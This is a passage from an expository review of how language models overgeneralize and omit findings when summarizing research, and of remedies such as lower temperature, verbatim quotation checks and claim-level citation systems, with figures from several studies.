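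Lowering the temperature is the more promising of the two remedies, but the evidence for it is narrower. The researchers generated only 400 summaries at a temperature of 0, all of them from abstracts. Setting the temperature required an API, a connection through which programs use a model, and they had API access to only five of the ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 2. They used the other five (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and the two newer Claude models) through chat websites, so the comparison can't have included them. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature.

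There is also no general reason why a low temperature should make a summary more accurate. It makes the model choose its most probable wording more often, and that wording may be an overgeneralization. It helps if the narrower wording is already the most probable. If "finds" had started with the 70% probability, a temperature of 0 would have produced "finds" every time.

### Is a change of tense an error?

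The argument for counting a change from past to present tense is that a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends the result to other people and times. Whether to count it matters because tense largely determines the main counts. In all eight combinations of model and prompt that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This is because a generic is in the present tense by definition, and a recommendation usually is in practice.

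Changes of very different seriousness therefore count equally. In the coffee example, little changes except the tense. In another example from the same category, a study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o turned this association into a cause by writing that each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, but the source reported only that two specific doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary also omitted the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index.

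The coding can also miss overgeneralizations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes instructions for writing finance texts meant to make a model drop qualifiers. In one sample sentence, adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A careless summary might be "digital advisory adoption rose 12%", which seems to apply everywhere. Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme would probably classify this summary as restricted because it is still in the past tense. The same would be true of the bug-detector summary if it read "The detector found 90% of bugs".

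Tense does affect how broadly readers think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and biomedicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". They rated how broadly each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across all the groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics.

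The drop was 0.49 points larger for psychologists than for laypeople, and 0.24 points larger for biomedical researchers. Laypeople still read past-tense findings broadly. Changing the tense therefore affects how specialists, at least, interpret a finding, but keeping the past tense may do little to stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. They did not test that instruction.

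### Is the abstract the right baseline?

Grawitch argues in the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are unusually cautious. Authors interpret and extend their findings in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. On this view, many of the shifts to broader claims are ordinary scientific inference, and the researchers measured how summaries depart from the wording of abstracts but did not show that the broader claims are unjustified.

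Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this in their paper, saying that generalizations can be justified and useful and that they didn't assess whether the evidence supported the ones they found. But they reply that a user who asks only for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings. Peters also told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalization can seem harmless or even helpful until you notice it has changed the meaning of the research.

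Their reply is convincing for the summaries of abstracts, because the model received only the abstract and had no discussion section to draw on. Grawitch's objection is stronger for full articles, but the experts who summarized the same articles did not significantly broaden the conclusions, which partly answers it. Those experts were specialists writing for other specialists, however, and the researchers acknowledge that a university press office might generalize more.

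The choice of journals may matter more than the choice of abstracts. Generalized conclusions appeared in 108 of the 200 abstracts and 20 of the 100 medical ones, which leaves 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. For the four older models, with the simple prompt and a temperature of 0.7, the same subtraction gives 83 to 91 generalized summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts, so almost all of the net increase came from medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense.

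Engineering and computer science papers often state results in the present tense ("our method outperforms"). That would make them similar to the multidisciplinary half, so this coding would show few shifts even when a summary dropped important limits. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't analyze technical papers separately.

### Do the results hold for later models?

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in March 2025, and the results don't show a trend that can be safely extended to later models. With the simple prompt, the rate for medical abstracts rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, then fell with ChatGPT-4.5. It rose with each Claude model tested. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. If so, the rate could rise or fall whenever a developer changes its training.

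Grawitch ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and because it used a single article, it shows little more than that the problem isn't inevitable.

The follow-up study gives a reason to keep checking. Peters and colleagues asked models and people which of four wordings best reports a statistically significant finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the humans and most often chose "This study suggests". Choosing a sentence from a list is a different task from summarizing a paper, so these figures aren't rates of overgeneralization in summaries.

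### More specific prompts and the yeast pilot

A prompt could instead name the qualifiers to keep, such as the population, the comparison, the test conditions and the period. This is more specific than a general request to avoid inaccuracies. None of Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts did this, so their negative result isn't evidence against it. A prompt can go further by requiring a named field for each qualifier.

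*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) compared a wider range of prompts in a small pilot. Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each summarized eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology using seven prompts, producing 336 summaries. The researchers scored each summary by its similarity to the abstract. The figures below are averages of six similarity scores.

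| Prompt | Mean score |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" followed by the abstract | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| The same request with five section headings | 0.576 |
| "Summarise:" with one key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| "Summarise:" with two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| "Summarise:" with one random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| "Summarise:" with two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

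A program chose the "key" sentences by how close they were in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion". The random sentences came from the rest of the abstract and were meant as a control, but they raised the scores most. The improvement therefore can't be due to directing the models to the most important content. Repetition may have encouraged the models to copy. They could write up to 300 tokens and the longest abstract had about 304, so they had room to copy nearly all of even that one.

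Similarity scores can't distinguish copying from accurate summarizing. One of the six, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share. In its simplest form it is:

ROUGE-1 recall = words of the source that also appear in the summary ÷ all words in the source

If the source sentence is "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients", the summary "The drug did reduce deaths in older patients" matches eight of the nine words and scores 0.89, although it reverses the finding. The fair paraphrase "Mortality among the elderly stayed the same with treatment" matches only "the" and scores 0.11. Other scores, such as BERTScore, also count words with similar meanings, which helps with paraphrase, but they still measure overall resemblance rather than whether each claim follows from the source.

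Omissions lower the score whether the missing words were background or the only mention of a limitation. A summary could omit a key fact and still raise its score by copying two unimportant sentences. The request for a "concise" abstract probably scored worst because a shorter text usually has less in common with the original. Without a human check of the summaries, the pilot can't show that any of the prompts reduced fabrication, distortion or omission.

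## Verbatim quotations attached to a summary

The yeast pilot couldn't distinguish copying from accurate summarizing. Copying is more useful in a *quote-grounded summary*, where the model quotes a short passage from the source beside each claim and a program checks by string matching that the passage appears there. This check doesn't need a second language model or a list of key facts, and it reliably catches invented quotations. But it doesn't show that a quotation supports the claim beside it, and a summary with genuine quotations can still omit what the reader most needs to know.

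### How the check works

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach with GopherCite, a question-answering system built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite wrote an answer, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page as a single string. Special symbols between the parts let a program separate them and make sure the quotation was verbatim, while people judged whether it supported the answer.

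Some later systems also tolerate small copying errors. Such a check works roughly like this:

1. The model returns each claim with the name of a source and the words it has copied.
2. The program converts the quotation and the source to the same format, so that capitals, line breaks and curly quotation marks make no difference.
3. It searches the source for the quotation. If it finds an exact match, it accepts the quotation and records the position.
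4. If it doesn't, it finds the most similar passage in the source. If the similarity is above a set threshold, it accepts the quotation but replaces the model's wording with the source's.
5. Otherwise, it rejects the quotation. The model can try again, and if it keeps failing, the program removes or flags the claim.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, use approximate matching in one version of FullCite, a system that answers questions from supplied documents. They measure similarity by shared words:

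similarity = words that appear in both passages ÷ different words that appear in either

FullCite's threshold is 0.7. After three failed retries, it declines to answer.

A threshold like this can let serious errors through. Suppose the bug-detector paper contains the sentence "The authors did not test it on naturally occurring bugs" and the model drops the "not". The two versions share nine of the ten distinct words, so the similarity is 0.9 and the quotation passes. Step 4 limits the damage because the reader then sees the original sentence. A developer could also require numbers and negations to match exactly.

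Having the model copy the words and letting a program locate them is safer than asking the model for a page or line number. A wrong quotation usually matches nothing, so the program can catch it, whereas a wrong position still leads to some text, and the program can't tell that it's wrong without judging what the text means. Positions also change when software converts a PDF to plain text. The quotation must be long enough to be distinctive, since "45 of 50" could also appear in a paragraph about somebody else's detector. FullCite requires at least 20 characters.

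Developers can also prevent copying errors altogether with *constrained decoding*. Once the model begins a quotation, the software lets it choose only tokens that continue a passage in the source. GopherCite used this technique because, after its first round of training, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time without it. But every quotation then matches the source, including one the model chose only because it had to quote something. A failed match can be a useful sign that the evidence doesn't exist, and constrained decoding removes that sign.

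### A true quotation under a misleading claim

A matched quotation can seem to settle three questions at once: whether the words exist, whether they establish the claim, and whether they represent the source. String matching answers only the first. Suppose the main result in the bug-detector paper reads, "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs that we planted in Python files." A model could produce any of these pairs:

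| Claim | Quotation | Do the words exist? | Do they establish the claim? | Do they represent the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector runs in real time | "runs in real time on a laptop" | No | No | No |
| The detector runs in real time | "found 45 of 50 bugs" | Yes | No | No |
| The detector finds 90% of bugs | "found 45 of 50 bugs" | Yes | They seem to | No |
| The detector finds 90% of bugs | "found 45 of 50 bugs that we planted in Python files" | Yes | No | Yes, for this result |
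| The detector found 45 of 50 bugs planted in Python files | "found 45 of 50 bugs that we planted in Python files" | Yes | Yes | Yes, for this result |

The claim "The detector finds 90% of bugs" overgeneralizes whichever quotation is attached, but a judge can detect this only from the longer one. If the model stops copying after "bugs", a judge who compares the claim with the quotation confirms that 45 of 50 is 90% and doesn't see the limit on the result, which is in the omitted text.

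The programmers won't learn about the false alarms even from the accurate claim in the last line. String matching can't detect that omission, because a missing fact has no quotation to check.

### How accurately models quote

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about cardiovascular disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a verbatim quotation to each claim. The program that matched quotations to the guidelines ignored formatting differences and allowed an ellipsis within a quotation, but did not accept rewording. The table gives results for eight of the models as percentages of each model's claims.

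| Model | With a citation | With a matching quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.5% | 51.0% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 50.1% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
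| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |

The first two columns use no attribution window, so a quotation counts only for the sentence it is attached to. In the last two, a quotation can also count for the nearest earlier claim.

Eleven of the 14 models attached a matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models that sometimes left claims uncited or copied quotations inaccurately. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of an answer, and about a third of its quotations did not match the source.

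Zhang and colleagues replaced tables and figures with text descriptions written by GPT-4o, so a "verbatim" quotation from a table matches the description, and would still match if the description were wrong. This problem would probably be at least as common with technical papers, because they often report their main results in tables.

Copying was much less accurate in a system that works with research papers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, describe a tool that helps geoscientists interpret their data in the light of published findings. GPT-5 mini combines findings from several papers into short "insights", each with supporting passages. The researchers used a program to check all 1,338 passages from 394 insights:

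| Match with the source | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | 24.1% |
| Near-verbatim (at least 90% similar) | 41.9% |
| Paraphrased (60% to 90% similar) | 26.8% |
| No adequate match | 7.3% |

These are pooled figures for eight collections of papers, four in geoscience and the others in architecture and computer science. The share with at least a 60% match ranged from 76.2% for papers on microalgae to 100% for two other collections.

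In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini copied 96.7% of its quotations exactly. Much of the difference from EVis+ is probably due to the task. Zhang and colleagues put the guideline text in the prompt and required exact copying, while EVis+ searched a store of PDFs and merged findings from different papers. Errors in converting the PDFs to text may also have turned some exact quotations into near matches. A developer can't assume that a model will quote as accurately in one system as in another.

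Yang and colleagues count any passage with at least 60% similarity as grounded, a generous threshold that a passage could meet even after losing "in rats" or "did not". The search also revealed wrong attributions. For 57 of the 1,240 grounded passages, the best match was in a different paper from the one the model had named. A program can correct these mistakes because the search identifies the paper that contains the match.

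### Whether the quotation supports the claim

After the string match, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compare each claim with its quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached matching quotations to nearly all its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Claude Opus 5 wrote many long sentences, which are harder to support, but GPT-5.4 did better at every sentence length.

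Adding up the judge's counts for all 14 models gives 7,049 claims with at least one matching quotation:

- The quotations fully supported 3,902 claims (55%).
- In 2,725 cases (39%), the claim included something the quotations didn't cover, or the quotations didn't support it at all.
- In 420 cases (6%), the claim overstated what was in the quotations.
- In two cases, the quotations contradicted the claim.

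For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation didn't mention when to start. Additions like this are seldom fabrications. The researchers had a model search the supplied guideline text for evidence covering 2,607 partly supported claims with additions. For 2,453 of them (94%), it returned a passage that passed the string match. In most cases, the model that wrote the claim had probably read the evidence but quoted too little of it.

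The 420 overstatements are closer to distortions. Some turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or extended it to more patients, and a few presented an association as a cause. The 6% figure isn't the distortion rate of the answers, because the judge was given only the question, the claim and the quotations. It would approve "The detector finds 90% of bugs" if the quotation ended before the word "planted". The study also didn't test whether the answers omitted anything.

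DeepSeek's verdicts as judge agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). Grok 4.3 was a stricter judge, finding full support for 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims, compared with DeepSeek's 73.5%. Both models therefore found that many quoted claims lacked full support, but the exact share depends on the judge.

Yeginbergen and colleagues likewise found that models are better at choosing the right document than the right passage within it. They scored two small open models out of 100, penalizing both wrong choices and missed ones. On biomedical questions, with prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58 for documents and 6 for passages, and Gemma 3 12B scored 37 and 29.

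### Quotations out of context

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions using word-for-word quotations from web pages and other sources. Of 1,383 sampled citations in these answers, only three failed, all because the quotation misrepresented its context. In one, GPT-4 answered a question about property rights in India with "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", which came from a multiple-choice exercise that asked students which of two statements was correct.

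The low count is encouraging, but the conditions favored it. Quotations made up 82% of the words in the answers, which left little room for a claim to go beyond its evidence. The quotations also came from excerpts of about 1,000 characters, so an evaluator working from an excerpt would probably have missed a qualification elsewhere in the document, which in a technical paper may be ten pages away. When GPT-4 rewrote the quoted answers as concise prose, 23 of 998 citations failed, usually because the new sentence was more specific than the quotation.

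In a more extreme example, GopherCite was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, and human raters marked the answer as supported. Leaving out "in a novel" misleads readers in the same way as leaving out "planted". On TruthfulQA, a test designed to provoke false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. TruthfulQA measures factuality, so these figures don't show how often summaries are unfaithful.

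Yang and colleagues provide a clearer example from research papers. They had seven researchers review sets of insights, and one noticed a statement that carbon dioxide above 10% reduces the growth of algae, although the cited paper had tested only the 10% level. The audit could not detect this overgeneralization because the quoted passage existed. The researcher who noticed it was the only one of the seven who described themselves as a novice in the field.

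A quotation can also come from the wrong part of a paper. A sentence in the related work section may describe somebody else's result, yet it will match the paper's text just as well as a sentence reporting the paper's own findings. An early prototype of EVis+ did not distinguish between the two, and the geoscientist working with the developers soon lost trust in it. The developers then changed the prompt to ask for a paper's own empirical results.

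None of these studies measured how often selective quotation misleads readers of technical summaries. The examples show that selective quotations can mislead even when every quoted word is genuine.

### Does a quotation requirement change what a summary omits?

None of the studies discussed so far measured fact coverage for the same model with and without a quotation requirement. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) comes closest, but it concerns question answering. It trained Llama 2 7B Chat to quote more from Wikipedia, which also made the model more truthful. On one set of questions, the model's quoting score rose from 34.9 to 54.5, while its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose only from 22.4 to 24.2. But ROUGE-L has the same weakness as ROUGE-1, so a stable score doesn't show that the answers kept the same key facts.

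Requiring quotations could increase omission because they take up space. Worledge and colleagues' quoted answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for the concise rewrites. In a summary with a strict word limit, a long quotation about detected bugs might leave no room to mention the false alarms. Placing quotations behind links, outside the word count, would avoid this.

Some facts also have no sentence that a model could quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require evidence about the occupation of every president. Technical papers have the same problem when the important fact is something the authors didn't do. If the bug-detector paper had never mentioned that the detector wasn't tested on real bugs, a careful reader could still notice the gap, but a model would have nothing to quote.

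On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages, FullCite declined to answer 41.7% of the time with approximate matching and 56.6% with constrained decoding, compared with 3.5% and 5.0% on biomedical questions. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that many of the Wikipedia passages did not state the answer explicitly, although they had already removed about 350 ASQA questions for that reason. When a user asks a single question, a refusal is better than an invented quotation, and the user can see that the system refused. But if a summarizer silently drops each claim that lacks a quotation, the reader sees a shorter summary with no sign that anything is missing.

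Models may also tend to quote what comes first. When FullCite's models were given five biomedical documents and guided only by a prompt, 81.8% of their citations were to the first two. The study didn't test whether position within a document has the same effect. If it does, quotations will tend to come from a paper's abstract and introduction, and readers will more easily miss limitations discussed near the end.

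Worledge and colleagues recorded some omissions in quoted answers. Their figures imply that 17 of 554 sampled answers failed to quote the part of the sources that contained the answer. When asked who played a character's mother in the series *30 Rock*, GPT-4 quoted a sentence beginning "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never named the actress. There is no corresponding count for unquoted answers, so the quotation requirement may not have caused these omissions. It might even prevent omissions in other cases by making the model return to the source.

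### Remedies for selective quotation

The best-tested remedy is to ask for more complete quotations. Zhang and colleagues originally asked models for "a SHORT verbatim passage", then revised the prompt to ask for one that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". Quotations became 27% longer on average. Among claims with a matching quotation, the share with full support rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini still had fewer fully supported claims overall, because it attached matching quotations to fewer claims. The test measured only support, and a quotation can support every point in a claim but omit the next sentence of the source, which limits that claim.

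A program could supply that next sentence by finding the quotation in the paper and showing the whole paragraph to the reader and the LLM judge, whatever the model chose to copy. This would probably reveal that "The detector finds 90% of bugs" is misleading if the same paragraph said the bugs were planted, but not if the paper explained this only several pages earlier. None of these studies tested whether the extra context helps a judge or reader notice selective quotation. Researchers could test this by cutting quotations just before a qualifier and measuring how often judges object with and without the surrounding paragraph.

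Another option is to require a quotation from the limitations section. For the bug detector, this might show that nobody tested it on real bugs. However, the false alarms would probably be in the results and the planted bugs in the methods. Some papers have no limitations section, and others list only generic caveats, which a model could quote to satisfy the rule. These studies didn't test this remedy either. Requiring one quotation per key fact would be more precise, but it needs a list of key facts.

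Menick and colleagues suggest using a second agent to look for quotations against each claim. It could answer "The detector finds 90% of bugs" with "bugs that we planted in Python files", even if those words were far from the original quotation in the paper. They did not test this. The method is better suited to catching distortion than omission. If a summary left out the detector's false-alarm rate, for example, an agent looking only for counterevidence would have no reason to quote it, because it doesn't contradict any claim about how many bugs the detector found.

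## Citations attached to each claim

A citation shows the reader where to find the source's words without quoting them. In a *claim-cited summary*, every claim links to the part of the source that should establish it. Links take up almost no room, and one claim can have several. "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs planted by the authors" could link to the results section for the numbers and to the methods section for where the bugs came from, even if the sections are ten pages apart.

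Citation coverage, the share of a summary's claims that carry a link, is easy to confuse with fact coverage. If all three claims in the third bug-detector summary have links, its citation coverage is 3/3, but its fact coverage is still 3/5, because omitted facts don't lower citation coverage. Most research on text with a citation for each claim measures only whether the linked passages support the claims. The simplest way to score better on that measure is to delete every unsupported sentence, but some of those sentences contain key facts.

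### Working links and unsupported claims

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Their links can open correctly and lead to relevant pages without supporting the claims they are attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of commercial agents, warns that such links can hide factual errors and give readers a false sense of trust.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written financial research, found that 10% to 20% of the claims could not be verified from their citations. One report said that the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but linked to the authority's page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but linked to a page that had never existed. A program that only checks whether links work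 would approve the false claim about Amazon and reject the true one about Synopsys.

Published estimates of how often AI citations support their claims vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks used different tasks and grading, so the gap may be due to the tests as much as the agents.

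### How much text to cite

In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark that set the pattern for later work. It uses an entailment model to score citations in two ways:

citation recall = statements that their cited passages support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute to that support ÷ all citations

Neither score requires a list of key facts, so citation recall doesn't measure omission.

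A system can cite a whole document, a passage, a sentence or an extracted claim. Short citations should be quicker to check, but models seem to have trouble choosing them. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. Four open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-OSS 120B, then answered 585 questions and requests, citing the blocks. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, because statements citing larger blocks would otherwise have more evidence behind them.

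An LLM judge scored the citations by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, its F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence blocks and 0.67 with eight-sentence blocks. Blocks of four or eight sentences were best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. For summaries of long government reports, Llama 3.3 70B did best with 16-sentence blocks. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with block size.

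This is probably because sentences depend on their neighbors. Suppose a paper contains the sentences "We planted 50 bugs in Python files. The detector found 45 of them." If a model cites only the second sentence, the reader can't tell what "them" refers to, and so can't confirm the claim from the citation even if it is accurate.

Some of the improvement may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a block as relevant if any part of it was relevant, which favors large blocks. Under this rule, GPT-OSS 120B's precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with 16-sentence blocks. The researchers point out that recall, which the rule can't inflate, usually fell at the largest sizes. That is good evidence against very large blocks, but it doesn't show how much of the gain over single sentences comes from the scoring.

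They also didn't measure how quickly people check citations of different sizes. "Sentence-level" citations aren't always short. For statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, the models cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant.

### How CAMS builds a summary

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tries to keep citations short without losing their context. The paper's system, CAMS, summarizes groups of news articles about the same event in five steps:

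1. **Extract.** Claude Opus 4.8 breaks each article into atomic claims, about 21 on average, and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with a name. It also copies the words that back up the claim. A program finds those words in the article by string matching and stores their position. It discards the 3% of claims whose quotations it can't find.
2. **Merge.** The system groups claims with similar meanings, then uses an entailment model to confirm that each follows from the other. Without this check, it might merge "30 killed" with "47 killed". A merged claim keeps the links to all its sources. The system also looks for contradictions between claims that it did not merge.
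3. **Select.** A small model scores each merged claim for importance and for how well its own quotations support it. The program then picks claims one at a time, with a penalty for repetition, until no remaining claim scores above a threshold.
4. **Rewrite.** Opus turns the selected claims into prose and ends each sentence with the codes of the claims it used. It sees the claims but not the articles.
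5. **Verify.** A second entailment model checks that the linked text supports the whole sentence, and then each atomic claim within it, which catches an unsupported clause at the end of an otherwise correct sentence. If a sentence fails, the system looks for a better link or rewrites the sentence. After two failed repairs, it deletes it.

The rule for the third step is:

score of a claim = importance and support score − 0.5 × its highest similarity to any claim already selected

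In one example, three articles reported that a drug recall was Class I, the most serious kind, so CAMS merged these reports into one claim with three links. The company blamed an outside solvent supplier for the contamination, but investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS marked these two claims as contradictory. When the model wrote a summary from a single prompt, it mentioned the supplier and left out the investigators' finding.

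Most omissions happen by design in the selection step, where the system selects which claims to include. It learns to do this from human-written news summaries and gives more weight to claims that several articles repeat. Repetition is a reasonable sign of importance in news, but a technical paper may repeat its main result in the abstract, introduction and conclusion and mention only once that the detector was never tested on real bugs. A selector that favors repeated claims would probably drop that limitation, although this is an inference, because Guan tested only English news.

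### A guaranteed link without guaranteed support

Guan distinguishes between whether a sentence links to real source text and whether that text supports it. CAMS guarantees only the link, however badly the models perform, because the program stores the positions itself and deletes any sentence whose codes it can't read. Guan lists five ways the linked text can fail to support the sentence. The examples below apply them to the bug-detector paper, and the rates come from tests on news.

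| What goes wrong | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted claim misreads its quotation | "found 45 of 50 bugs" becomes "found all but five bugs in the code" | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| The model fills in the wrong name, time or place | "it" becomes the name of an older detector | 12% of claims |
| The program finds the quotation in the wrong place | "45 of 50" matches a sentence about somebody else's detector | 4% |
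| The system merges claims that aren't equivalent | "finds planted bugs" merges with "finds bugs" | 3% |
| An entailment model misjudges the text | The verifier approves "The detector finds 90% of bugs" | See below |

For the last type, contradictions, Guan reports that the entailment model was right about 81% of those it flagged and found 65% of those it should have found. These figures don't show how often the verifier wrongly approves a sentence, but the human evaluation gives a rough idea. Every sentence in a finished summary has passed the verifier, yet annotators found that 11% of the claims lacked full support.

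Most of these failures can cause distortions, but none is an omission, because the list covers only sentences the system wrote. Omission begins in the first step. The extracted claims contained 81% of the important facts in the human-written summaries, so about a fifth were missing before CAMS selected anything.

### Citing before, during or after writing

A system can write a summary first and search for citations afterwards, add citations as it writes, or choose the evidence before writing. In 2024, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues proposed the last approach in "Attribute First, then Generate". Their system selects short stretches of the source, writes each sentence from some of them, and cites the ones it used.

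To test whether citing before writing matters, Guan tried a version of CAMS that used the same claims, selection and rewriting model but added the links afterwards, by searching for the claims that best supported each finished sentence. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version. Guan considers this a small difference and concludes that citing first guarantees that every sentence has a link but adds little accuracy. When the links were added afterwards, 11% of the sentences had none, and the others linked to fewer sources.

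Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Their "coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the output and is unrelated to fact coverage. Their "correctness" is an average of citation precision and recall. The table gives their main results for each data set.

| Data | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
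|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses. In their human evaluation, the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers cited this way, compared with 69% of answers cited during writing. But the methods they compared also searched for evidence in different ways, and better search made more difference than timing. On FEVER, adding a search step raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing. On scientific papers, timing hardly mattered. Guan's comparison isolates timing better, though it covers only one system.

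Choosing the evidence first might also change what a summary leaves out. *Where did you get that?* (Violet B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo either summarized documents directly or paraphrased sentences that another program had extracted. Some of the documents were cyber threat reports, which are closer to technical literature than ordinary news is. Analysts more often found full support for the paraphrased summaries, but support was easier to find for these. The search for supporting sentences covered only the extract, which was typically about five sentences long for the news summaries, and analysts saw three sentences at a time.

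Direct and paraphrased summaries had similar word overlap with human-written ones. On the cyber reports, direct summaries scored 10.2 and paraphrased ones 9.3 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. There is no sign of a large loss of content, but word overlap can't show whether a summary kept a particular limitation.

### Whether the model used the evidence it cites

A link that a system adds after the model has written a claim can't show where the claim came from. The model might have written the claim from memory, and the search might then have found a passage that happens to support it. A citation that the model writes along with the claim can't show this either, because the model generates the citation too.

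*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cited evidence affects what a model writes. Its test is like COVERAGE-TRACE's, but it hides part of the input instead of changing a fact, then measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It compared the parts the model cited with those OmniTrace picked using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the input as it writes.

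For questions about documents, hiding OmniTrace's picks affected Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's answers 1.7 times as much as hiding the passages the model itself cited. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited passages had the larger effect. For questions about audio, Qwen2.5-Omni copied the sample citation from its instructions in 32 of the 120 answers that gave a time span.

Whether a cited passage supports a claim matters more to a reader checking the claim than whether the model used the passage, though the reverse may be true for a developer investigating why a model fabricates. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when they asked it to cite its evidence. They did not measure omission or distortion, but the result is relevant to both because it shows that asking for citations can change the content of an answer. A fair test of claim-cited summaries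 should therefore compare their fact coverage with that of summaries written without citations.

### Results on news

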